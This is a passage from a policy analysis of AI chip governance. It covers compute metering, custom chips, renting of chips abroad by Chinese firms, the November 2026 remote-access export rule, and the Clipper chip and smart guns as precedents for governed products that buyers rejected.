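A law that applies to both developers can get them to the better result, but they will want it only if *R* is greater than *E*. If exposure cost each developer $60 million, metering both would leave each $10 million worse off, and they would have good reason to oppose the law.

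A meter that only counts operations gives a developer almost no *R*, because the rival can carry on as before unless there is also a limit. In one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations, a developer cuts research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing to 20% and uses more of the rest to serve customers. A developer could benefit greatly if its rival made that cut, but the limit would apply to both companies, so *E* must include the developer's own lost research.

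The law also has to make the expected fine for cheating larger than the savings. A developer that secretly evades the scheme saves $30 million, so a $60 million fine is large enough only if the chance of detection is above 50%. The expected fine is $24 million at a 40% chance of detection and $36 million at 60%.

A voluntary scheme can survive if each developer sees its rival's reports and would quit as soon as the rival did. Suppose the payoffs in the table apply to each reporting period. A developer that quits earns 50 once and nothing afterwards, while one that stays earns 20 every period while the race lasts. If *q* is the chance that the race continues into the next period, staying is worth 20/(1 − *q*) in total, which is at least 50 when *q* is 0.6 or more. In general, *q* must be at least *E*/*R*.

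Frequent reports therefore help. Dean and Larsen suggest one every two weeks, and few developers would expect the race to end that soon. If reports were annual, a company that thought it was months from a decisive lead might quit and hope to win before anyone found out.

Each rival outside the scheme makes it less attractive to a developer. If a developer has four rivals and restraining each one is worth $12.5 million to it, at least three must be in the scheme to cover an exposure cost of $30 million. An American law that left out Chinese developers could therefore restrain too few rivals to cover that cost.

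The leading developer may have the most reason to resist metering because its secrets are the most valuable, but a limit that slows everyone equally also keeps it in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. A leader is therefore likely to object more to a scheme that only reveals its work than to one that also slows its rivals.

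### Custom chips

A governance feature in Nvidia's firmware has no effect on a chip that Nvidia didn't design. Google has its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was developing a chip with Broadcom. Companies design custom chips mainly to save money and depend less on Nvidia, so the spread of these chips is not evidence that developers dislike governance features. But a developer with good custom chips might pay nothing extra to avoid a feature on merchant chips, which anyone can buy.

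Smaller buyers can't afford to design their own chips. CSIS put the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million. Spread over a million chips, $500 million adds $500 to each. Spread over 10,000, it adds $50,000 to each before manufacturing, which is more than the $30,000 price of a finished Nvidia chip.

The law can still cover custom chips if it defines the chips it covers by performance. As introduced, the Chip Security Act applied to chips in two export-control classes, 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS. These classes depend on technical specifications rather than who makes the chip, so Google would need a security mechanism on a sufficiently powerful TPU before sending it to a data centre abroad, but not to use the same TPU in Iowa.

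A metering mechanism on a TPU could also leave Google checking itself, because Google designs the chip, controls its software and often runs the data center that houses it. The mechanism would count as a governance feature only if someone outside Google could read the results. When Anthropic rents TPUs, Google is the outside party, but it also sells a competing model, Gemini. Anthropic might reasonably prefer an independent auditor to a more detailed meter run by Google.

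Any meter for frontier developers would have to cover several kinds of chip. Dean and Larsen's sample log contains Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium, which they convert into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. A developer could cheat by understating the conversion rate. If a TPU does as much work as an H100 but counts as only 0.7 of one, a developer with 100,000 TPUs can hide the work of 30,000 H100s. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish their rates, which would at least let outsiders challenge them.

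Each type of chip would need its own years of preparation, so a rule that started with Nvidia could leave custom chips ungoverned for a long time. Petrie and Aarne suggest instead modifying the network component attached to each chip, which other companies might be able to do without the chip designer's involvement.

### Exemptions and lobbying

American developers and cloud companies may also get an easier way to comply. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have let a US-headquartered company periodically certify that all its chips were accounted for, if the Secretary of Commerce first found that it kept "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of them. The option seems to have survived, since Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations among the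 methods in the bill. Google could use this option for its data centre in Finland, while a Finnish bank with the same chips would need an audit or a timing check.

Big developers can also help write the rules. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that Anthropic's proposal would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A threshold that high would limit what a regulator could do with a developer's records, so the developer would risk less by handing them over.

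Even willing developers may need help from Congress, because an agreement between rivals to limit their research could break competition law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

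### What the developers have said

Anthropic has taken the clearest position on chip tracking. It supports the Chip Security Act and left the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group, in September 2026 because the group was trying to block the Act, according to *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026). The group had urged Congress to remove the Act and two other export-control measures from the defence bill. Its members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, and a spokesperson called its opposition a "broad consensus position". This is only weak evidence of what Google or OpenAI thinks about tracking, because the group speaks for many companies and opposed three measures at once.

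Anthropic's support for the Act doesn't show that it would accept metering of its own clusters. The Act deals with the location of exported chips and would mainly hurt smugglers and the Chinese developers they supply, so Anthropic loses little by backing it.

Amodei's September essay relied on people for verification. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access much like an employee's, and called this the key step in making promises to slow down verifiable. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and has since begun working with such evaluators. Karpf reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, both responded favourably to the essay, though that is far short of agreeing to have their clusters metered.

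The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), addresses chip tracking by calling for the Chip Security Act and the same two companion bills, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Metering is less prominent. The sequel's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None is specifically a duty to meter chips or report computing.

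Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland prefers to cap the computing that companies use for AI research. Enforcing a cap requires a record of every chip, but testing a model's capabilities does not.

Amodei's speed limit would still be hard to verify without such records. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, it would bar a developer from using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland points out that the developer could run the model on hidden chips, or have it do the research through an apparent customer account and then bring the results back in-house. Evaluators can watch the clusters they know about, but they would need a full inventory to rule out hidden ones.

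Dean and Larsen admit their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents and a 20% research cap could use 26,000 of them for research instead of the permitted 20,000. That is a big overrun, but still far below the 66,000 it might use with no cap.

No large developer has yet had to choose between accepting a meter and using a good alternative, so any forecast of their behaviour is a judgement. After two years of a voluntary scheme, a reasonable starting estimate is that 15% of frontier developers' computing in the United States would be independently metered (range 5% to 40%). Under a law that covered custom chips and had serious penalties, the estimate would be 90% (range 75% to 98%). If the law covered only merchant chips, the estimate would apply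 only to the computing left after subtracting what developers do on TPUs, Trainium and other custom chips.

### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most demanding existing rules on disclosing computing. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also record how much computing and time the training took, and the Commission's AI Office can ask to see that record.

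American state laws refer to training compute mainly to define which companies they cover. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, but no developer has to publish how much computing it used. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar.

| Rule | Computing threshold | What the developer discloses about computing | Who receives it |
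|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for notification | That the model has crossed the threshold, and its training total on request | European Commission |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | No total | Nobody |
| Dean and Larsen's proposal | None for a single model | The share of all computing that goes to each purpose | The public, after an audit |

Rules based on individual models miss much of a developer's computing. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, or 8% of a year. The other 92% of the cluster's computing that year could include experiments that never lead to a released model.

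These laws have one advantage over a feature in Nvidia's chips, because they put the duty on the developer, who can't escape it by switching to TPUs.

Dean and Larsen propose first adding their disclosures to the SB 53 safety framework, so that misreporting carries a penalty, and later moving them to documents with more serious liability, such as financial reports. The move matters because SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. A developer that saved $30 million by cheating would still profit even if the state were certain to catch it, unless damage to its reputation cost it the rest of the savings.

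## Renting ungoverned computing power abroad instead of buying governed chips

A frontier developer can avoid a feature in Nvidia's chips by designing its own chips. Smaller buyers can't afford that, but they can rent time on ungoverned chips in a data centre abroad, sending instructions and receiving results over the internet. Nobody has to ship chips to the tenant, so the tenant doesn't need false customs papers or a middleman willing to risk prison.

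### How a barred user passes a location check

Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 1,000 chips in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. A landmark server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 1 millisecond of sending a request, which puts the chip at most 100 km away. The chip is where its owner said it was, so it passes the location check even though the company using it is in Shanghai.

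The company's engineers are about 3,800 km away, so their commands take at least 38 milliseconds to go there and back. The landmark doesn't time those commands. The delay hardly bothers the engineers, because the heavy traffic in a training run is between the chips.

A company that rents chips abroad can download the finished model to its own country. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and downloads in about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit a second. A location check can therefore keep chips out of China, but it doesn't stop Chinese companies from bringing home the models they train on those chips abroad.

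Other features work slightly better. A meter on the Johor chips would record the training run, but a regulator would need the data centre's customer list to know whose run it was. The issuer of an offline licence deals with the data centre's owner and learns about the tenant only by asking.

Renting also complicates the forecast because the tenant may still be using governed chips. If the Johor data centre runs Fleet Intelligence, as Nvidia now requires of foreign neoclouds, the tenant's work counts towards coverage even though the location check provides no information about that work. The assessor should count rented computing as covered only if the feature, or a rule that comes with it, can identify the tenant or the work.

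### How Chinese companies have rented abroad

Until November 2026, American export rules generally allowed companies to rent computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was outside its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could legally rent time on the same chip in a neighboring country.

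Many buyers rented ungoverned computing power abroad instead of buying governed chips. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's rental market. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers, or about 2,400 chips at eight per server. That November, the newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips owned by the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat in Jakarta.

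Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for possible diversion, operates on a much larger scale. It serves Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). That business is a separate issue from the allegation about missing chips, because Megaspeed could have kept all 136,000 of its GPUs in the right building and still supplied most of their computing power to Chinese customers.

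American officials began to look harder at overseas chip rentals in August 2026, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) that an American agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. By November the firms expected a crackdown. One major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in overseas capacity, and other companies had contacted data centres about reserving it, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). The report relies on three unnamed people, but the behaviour is what one would expect from customers who think they are about to lose access.

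Nobody has published a reliable total for this rented capacity. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes it, and so understates how much American computing power Chinese companies have been able to use.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect three days later, while the agency was still accepting comments. It sets one licence requirement for data centres that serve certain foreign companies and another for chips going to five countries.

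The data-centre requirement applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows they will go to a data centre that gives a covered company significant computing power. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. BIS will judge licence applications case by case.

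A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the data centre takes on covered customers after the sale. A data centre that was already serving such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

**What counts as significant.** The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is therefore equal to about 760 H100s, or roughly 200 to 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

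Garcia Herrero calls this threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, but it still leaves a tenant with a useful amount of computing power. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 760 H100s would perform just under 10²⁵ operations in a year, about the level at which the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk.

Access counts towards the limit whether it is at a single data centre or across several that are networked to share resources and work as one. An operator therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips between two networked buildings.

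**Who counts as Chinese.** A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran or Cuba. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered. A start-up whose Chinese founders moved the whole business to Singapore may not be, although data centres must check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

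The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The exemption is sensible because these systems pose little danger. But a location check can't confirm that a tenant is using the chips for recommendations, so the data centre would have to inspect the tenant's work or trust the tenant's account of it.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Under the rule, these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule excludes companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the required reports are filed monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

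That exclusion covers only the requirement for the five countries. An American cloud company can import chips into Johor without a licence, but it needs one to rent 1,000 H100s there to a company from Shanghai.

The rule's effect on earlier deals is less settled. BIS describes the data-centre requirement as a "logical extension" of existing controls, which already required a licence to export advanced chips for Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of past deployments with Chinese remote users. A data-centre operator that bought its chips for one Chinese tenant may face more legal risk than one that rented out spare capacity.

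### Limits set by Nvidia and its sellers

Nvidia acted before the government did. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia would require its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese.

After the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia chips reportedly went further and told neoclouds they would not supply GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a CNBC report that cited two people familiar with the matter.

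In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's quota would allow Chinese tenants to use 4,900. The rule allows about 760 without a licence, and the sellers allow none. The sellers' private limit is the strictest, so it matters most to an operator who wants more chips, but it has much less force over one who already has enough.

### What renting costs compared with owning

Renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). At the November rate, renting one chip continuously for a year costs about $63,000.

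The cost of owning a chip is harder to estimate, so this calculation assumes that a lawful buyer pays $80,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network, plus $1 an hour for electricity, space and staff. It also assumes that the chip lasts four years and then has no value.

| Cost per chip | Own | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day project, with no use for the chip afterwards | $82,200 | $15,500 |
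| 90-day project, with the chip in use for the rest of its life | $7,100 | $15,500 |
| Four years of continuous use | $115,000 | $252,000 |
| Cost per hour over the four years | $3.28 | $7.19 |

Owning a chip becomes cheaper than renting one after about 18 months of continuous use. Over four years, owning is cheaper if the chip's purchase price is below about $217,000. A smuggled chip could cost more than that, in which case a barred buyer would save money by renting even over four years. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings from owning, because a renter who signs a long contract would normally pay less than the index rate.

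A tenant can start work as soon as a data centre has chips available. An owner that has to wait six months for delivery, a building and perhaps an export licence loses 4,380 hours of work per chip, worth about $31,500 at the rental rate. That loss narrows the four-year gap but doesn't close it.

A petabyte of training data takes about nine days to send at 10 gigabits a second and three months at 1 gigabit a second, so carrying it abroad in suitcases, as the engineers did, can be faster. An organization whose data can't legally leave its country, such as a hospital, may not be able to rent abroad.

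The data centre's operator can see when a tenant's chips are busy, and so can Nvidia if its standard agent is running. A bank that rents chips abroad to avoid a usage meter could therefore expose its usage to two outside parties instead of one.

A tenant can lose access to rented chips because a law changes, a supplier threatens the operator, or the operator finds a better customer. The loss depends on whether the tenant has kept copies of its work. A tenant renting 1,000 chips wastes about $173,000 in rent if it loses one day's progress, and about $10.4 million if the operator holds the only copy and cuts the tenant off on day 60 of a 90-day run.

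### Which buyers renting suits

Renting has suited companies barred from owning chips because of where they are or who controls them. It gives them the newest hardware, and before the rule it was usually legal. Renting also suits a small group with one short, forbidden project, since the group has no hardware for an inspector to find once the project ends. Such a group would need an operator that asked few questions, or a respectable-looking company to sign the contract.

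Renting is a poor option for most lawful buyers who want to avoid governed chips. A government that already fears a foreign power could switch off its chips would also have to worry about a foreign provider cutting off its access. The extra cost of renting would also exceed the expected loss from a shutdown. At a 1% yearly chance of a very disruptive shutdown, the expected loss over four years is 39% of the hardware price, or about $31,500 on an $80,000 chip, while renting for four years would cost $137,000 more than owning.

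Renting ungoverned computing power abroad attracts barred buyers much more than lawful buyers with privacy or sovereignty concerns. This is unhelpful for the regulator, because the customers a location check was meant to catch leave, while most of the others stay on governed chips. However, many of the barred renters are ordinary commercial companies, so only some of the barred work that moves abroad is dangerous.

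### What the market did after the rule

Thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. Operators in Asia started looking for American customers instead. The chief executive of Liquid Compute, which publishes the rental index, said the operators were "trying to broker it into the US" (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*).

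These are signs that operators take the rule seriously. The 7% fall in rental prices is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price data start almost three weeks before the rule took effect and end only five days after. Existing Chinese tenants had until February to leave, so if BIS refuses most licences, the larger effect on prices should come then.

The resold chips could end up somewhere worse than the data centres they were meant for. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a vendor in Shenzhen said he also sells to Russians and Iranians. One vendor's account doesn't show how many chips are sold this way, but it is a reason to check the location of resold chips as well as new exports.

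### What averse buyers can still use

A tenant can stay under the limit by renting few chips from any one operator. If a company rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators, none of which has other covered customers, it has 3,500 chips and no operator needs a licence. The slow links between the sites would make it hard to use all 3,500 for one training run, but the company could run a separate job at each site. BIS set the limit at the computing power needed to train or run advanced models. A military laboratory running simulations may need far less, so the rule is weakest against military uses, which matter most under the narrow definition of danger.

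The rule also does not cover remote use of chips inside the United States, because it applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House has passed it, but the Senate has not.

Chips designed and made in China are outside American control, and a Chinese company can rent them at home. They are scarce and slower than American chips, so they are better suited to serving an existing model than to training a leading one.

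The rule applies when a data centre changes the use of covered Nvidia chips it already owns, however old they are. In practice, operators have more freedom with older chips than the law allows, because Fleet Intelligence can't confirm that Hopper chips are genuine, and an operator who isn't buying new chips can ignore the sellers' threats. Smuggled chips already in China are even easier to rent out, because their buyers haven't promised to screen customers. The January 2026 rule for H200-class exports requires Chinese recipients to do this to stop banned parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

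Lax jurisdictions will probably matter more as the five named countries get stricter. The rule also restores licence requirements for several existing country groups, whose members include Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Mexico is in none of these groups, so a Mexican company can still import advanced chips without a licence if its supplier has no knowledge of a covered tenant. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. BIS would first have to find the evasion, but in 2025 it had only six officers for most of Asia.

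A reasonable starting estimate, based on judgement, is that Chinese-headquartered companies will lose 60% of their overseas rented capacity by the end of 2027 (range 30% to 85%). The biggest unknown is how many licences BIS grants. Some of the companies that lose capacity will turn to smugglers. A location check could do more to stop them now than it could a year ago, when a company that failed to get smuggled chips could rent the same type of chip in Johor.

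## Clipper and smart guns: governed products that buyers rejected

Few buyers have yet had to choose between a governed AI chip and an ungoverned one, so forecasts of their choices rely heavily on judgement. An assessor can check that judgement against two older products that sold very badly: the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but left the American government a way to listen, and the smart gun, which fires only for people its owner has approved.

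### How Clipper's key escrow worked

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that encrypted calls on an ordinary phone line. It cost $1,295 and was meant for business executives, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023). The FBI feared that criminals would use it too. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper, a chip with a secret cipher from the National Security Agency, by promising to buy many of the new phones. AT&T recalled the original units when the government announced Clipper in 1993.

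Key escrow means giving a third party a copy of an encryption key to hold until the law allows its use. Each Clipper chip had a serial number and its own secret key, and two federal agencies each held half of that key. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a new key for the conversation. Each chip then sent its serial number and a copy of the conversation key encrypted with its secret key. Police authorized to tap the line could read the serial number, get the two halves of the secret key from the agencies, decrypt the conversation key and listen.

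Critics immediately asked why criminals would use encryption that the government had announced it could read. The cryptographer Matt Blaze listed this and other objections in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). People doubted that the government could protect the database of keys, and they didn't trust a cipher they couldn't inspect. Companies also saw little point in expensive encryption hardware when software was becoming able to do the encryption.

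Officials did not expect to catch every criminal, but they argued that most criminals use the same phones as everyone else, so many would end up using Clipper if it became the common standard. Wiretap figures give this argument some support. American courts authorised 1,154 wiretaps in 1994, about three-quarters of them in drug cases, which suggests that many dealers still did business on phones they knew the police could tap.

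Clipper could become the standard only if huge numbers of lawful customers bought it first. They did not, so it never became a common standard that criminals would end up using by default.

Evaders could also have bought a Clipper device and bypassed its police access. In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that a chip would accept any block of data that passed a 16-bit check, which one random block in 65,536 does. A user could try fake blocks until one passed, and police could not then unlock the message. This took about 40 minutes on the hardware he tested, too slow for starting a phone call but fast enough for sending a file.

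### Who bought the Clipper phones

The government was the only major customer for AT&T's Clipper phones, and most of the ones it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to Blaze's notes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. The FBI planned for 9,000 units at about $1,000 each, according to a February 1993 briefing in the archive of the privacy group EPIC (1993). Clipper was defunct by 1996.

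Nearly all the calls Clipper covered were the government's own, and it covered almost none of the risky calls.

Foreign buyers had stronger reasons to refuse. Both agencies holding the keys were American, so a French bank with Clipper phones would have let a foreign government decrypt its calls, with no say over when it did so. An American customer could at least hope that American courts would protect it. Nvidia cited Clipper as a warning in its 2025 post against kill switches, and the comparison is reasonable for sovereignty buyers.

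The added cost of escrow doesn't explain the poor sales. A programmed Clipper chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, and the FBI expected the phone to cost about the same with or without escrow. The price of the phone itself may have mattered more, because a secure call needs a device at each end and a customer had to spend over $2,000 to protect one line. The version without escrow might also have sold badly, but AT&T withdrew it before anyone could compare the two. Clipper is therefore good evidence that escrow did not attract buyers, but weaker evidence of how many it drove away.

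### Smart guns and the Smith & Wesson boycott

Smart guns recognise an authorised user by a fingerprint, a face, a PIN or a radio tag in a ring or watch. The owner decides who can fire the gun, so it is not strictly a governed product. The Colorado company Biofire, for example, makes a pistol that accepts up to five users, stores their biometric data only on the gun and has no wireless connection. Gun owners fought smart guns even though the technology gave outsiders no control over the weapon.

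In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, the largest American gun maker, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration in exchange for protection from pending lawsuits. The company promised to spend 2% of its firearms revenue on developing smart guns (White House, 2000) and to put the technology in all newly designed handguns (Department of Housing and Urban Development, 2000). It also accepted limits on magazine size and stricter rules for its dealers.

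Three days later the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun-rights lobby, called Smith & Wesson's agreement "a futile act of craven self-interest" in *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000). The company's sales fell by 40% during a boycott and it closed two factories, according to HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits*. Its British owner sold the company in 2001, and the Bush administration abandoned the agreement.

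The promise to develop smart guns probably didn't cause the boycott by itself. The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group that considered the agreement a sham, pointed out in *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* that the company had already been working on them. *Smith & Wesson*, an article in the shooting magazine Handloader, blamed the sales rules. Some dealers dropped the brand because they resented a manufacturer telling them how to run their shops.

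The agreement also promised Smith & Wesson preference in government contracts, which did not benefit those dealers. A chip maker could make the same mistake by accepting a governance feature in return for faster export approval and leaving its customers with the burden.

### New Jersey's trigger

In 2002 New Jersey passed a law requiring every handgun sold in the state to be a smart gun, starting three years after the first smart gun reached the market, according to SHOT Business' *Biofire Debuts Smart Gun* (2023). The first sale could be in any state, so a shop in Maryland could start the countdown to a ban on selling ordinary handguns in New Jersey by selling one smart gun.

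In 2014 a dealer in Rockville, Maryland, received death threats after deciding to stock the Armatix iP1, a German smart pistol (The Trace, 2016). A Nebraska dealer who did offer the gun asked Parloff not to print his surname or the name of his town (*Smart guns*, 2015).

The iP1 also cost nearly $1,800, at least three times as much as many pistols, and fired a small .22 calibre round that some owners thought too weak for self-defence, according to Fortune (2015). The Nebraska dealer told the magazine that he had sold some but wouldn't say how many. New Jersey's attorney general decided in 2014 that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition of a smart gun, so the three-year countdown never started.

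New Jersey dropped the mandate in 2019 and now requires gun shops to offer at least one smart gun once the state has approved a model. Even this milder rule discourages smart guns. In *Guest Testimony of Kai Kloepfer*, Kloepfer (2025), Biofire's chief executive, told a Massachusetts commission that the company would not submit its pistol to New Jersey's list because approval would force every gun shop in the state to stock it.

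### What people told survey researchers

Estimates of how many Americans would buy a smart gun vary widely. *Americans Doubt Reliability of 'Smart Guns'*, a poll published in 2013 by the NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, found that 14% of adults said they were likely to buy one. In a Johns Hopkins University survey two years later, the figure was 59%.

Differences in wording explain part of the gap. In its poll, the NSSF asked how likely people were to buy a gun whose "smart gun technology" let only certain approved users fire it. It also told them that the technology would rely on battery power, and 74% said such guns would be unreliable. The Johns Hopkins researchers asked how willing people would be to buy "a childproof gun that fires only for authorized users", and few people object to childproofing.

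In *Smart Guns, Dumb Survey* (2016), NSSF objected to the word "childproof" and to the use of a web panel, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than people reached by phone. It also saw no sign that the researchers had asked about price. These criticisms are fair, though NSSF has an obvious interest in the answer. NSSF's own mention of batteries may have put people off, just as "childproof" attracted them.

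A later Johns Hopkins survey of gun owners, conducted in 2016, included the extra cost of a smart gun. Only 18% said they were likely to buy one, compared with 43% of the owners in the earlier survey. NSSF (2019) noted that the survey's prices were well below what the guns were expected to cost, so even 18% may be too high.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Share interested |
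|---|---|---|---|
| NSSF, 2013 | 1,200 adults, by phone | Buying a gun with "smart gun technology" | 14% |
| Johns Hopkins, 2015 | 3,949 people, online | Buying a "childproof" gun | 59% (43% of gun owners) |
| Johns Hopkins, 2016 | 1,444 gun owners, online | Buying a personalised gun, given the extra cost | 18% |
| Morning Consult, 2022 | Adults | Interest in smart guns | 43% |

The Morning Consult figure comes from Gizmodo's *Firearm Enthusiasts Are Warming Up to Smart Guns*. A survey by Premise (2023) found even more interest, with 60% of gun owners interested in buying a smart gun. Interest in a product doesn't commit anyone to buying it, so an assessor has reason for caution on reading that most bank executives are "open to" governed chips.

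### Biofire's sales

Biofire began taking orders in April 2023 and shipped its first guns to customers in August 2024, according to Smoking Gun's *Biofire Ships First Smart Guns to Customers* (2024). Kloepfer said in April 2025 that the company had received "thousands" of deposits, but it has never published a sales figure.

About 8.1 million handguns reached the American market in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Lodestar launches biometric 9mm handgun into skeptical market*. If Biofire's "thousands" of deposits over those two years meant 10,000, they would equal about 0.06% of two years' supply at that rate, even if every deposit led to a sale.

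This comparison slightly understates the demand for smart guns. Biofire made few guns in 2024, sells a single model designed for home defence, and charges about $1,500, more than twice the price of an ordinary handgun. Some people who told researchers they would buy a smart gun may be waiting for a cheaper or more suitable one.

Buyers have a growing choice of smart guns. By June 2026, three were on sale in the United States, according to the Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026). One, from the Tennessee company Lodestar, costs under $1,000. None of the makers has disclosed its sales, and no major gun manufacturer has announced plans to make one.

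The board thinks the timing supports Biofire's argument that New Jersey's mandate held back smart guns, because products appeared only after the state dropped it. The timing is suggestive, but Biofire was founded in 2016, while the mandate was still law, and needed years to develop its gun. Cheaper sensors could also explain the timing.

### Who refused, and why

Lawful gun owners and dealers led the backlash against smart guns. Criminals had no need to join it because they could keep using ordinary guns. The most committed owners were also the most reluctant to buy smart guns. In the 2015 Johns Hopkins survey, 30% of people who owned several types of gun were unwilling to buy a childproof one, compared with 18% of all respondents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Access to safer guns is favored by most in U.S., poll finds* (2016).

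The few owners who wanted smart guns were often those who needed them least. Cassandra Crifasi, who worked on the 2016 Johns Hopkins survey, told KUNC in *Very Few Gun Owners Want to Buy a Smart Gun* (2019) that safe storage was already common among likely buyers. A smart gun does little for a child whose parents keep their pistol in a safe. This is adverse selection, though the buyers have done nothing wrong, and a voluntary chip scheme could have the same problem if it mostly attracted companies that already kept careful records.

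Fear of a later mandate explains the threats and boycotts better than dislike of the feature does. The NRA wrote in *Poll Finds Americans Skeptical of So-called Smart Guns* (2013) that it did not oppose new firearm technology, but worried about "opening the door to a ban" on all other guns. Kloepfer said that Biofire's own customers often raise this fear. The company has promised to fight any mandate. *The Real Issue With Smart Guns That Media Keeps Missing* (Bearing Arms, 2025) accepted that Biofire opposes mandates, but remained hostile to smart guns because some politician might impose a mandate anyway.

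Ordinary buyers had more practical reasons to refuse. In the 2016 survey, 70% of gun owners worried that the gun would not work when they needed it, and more than half worried about the price. Even gun owners who had never heard of New Jersey's law might not want a pistol that needs a battery. Sales stayed small after the state dropped its mandate, so removing that threat was not enough to create a large market.

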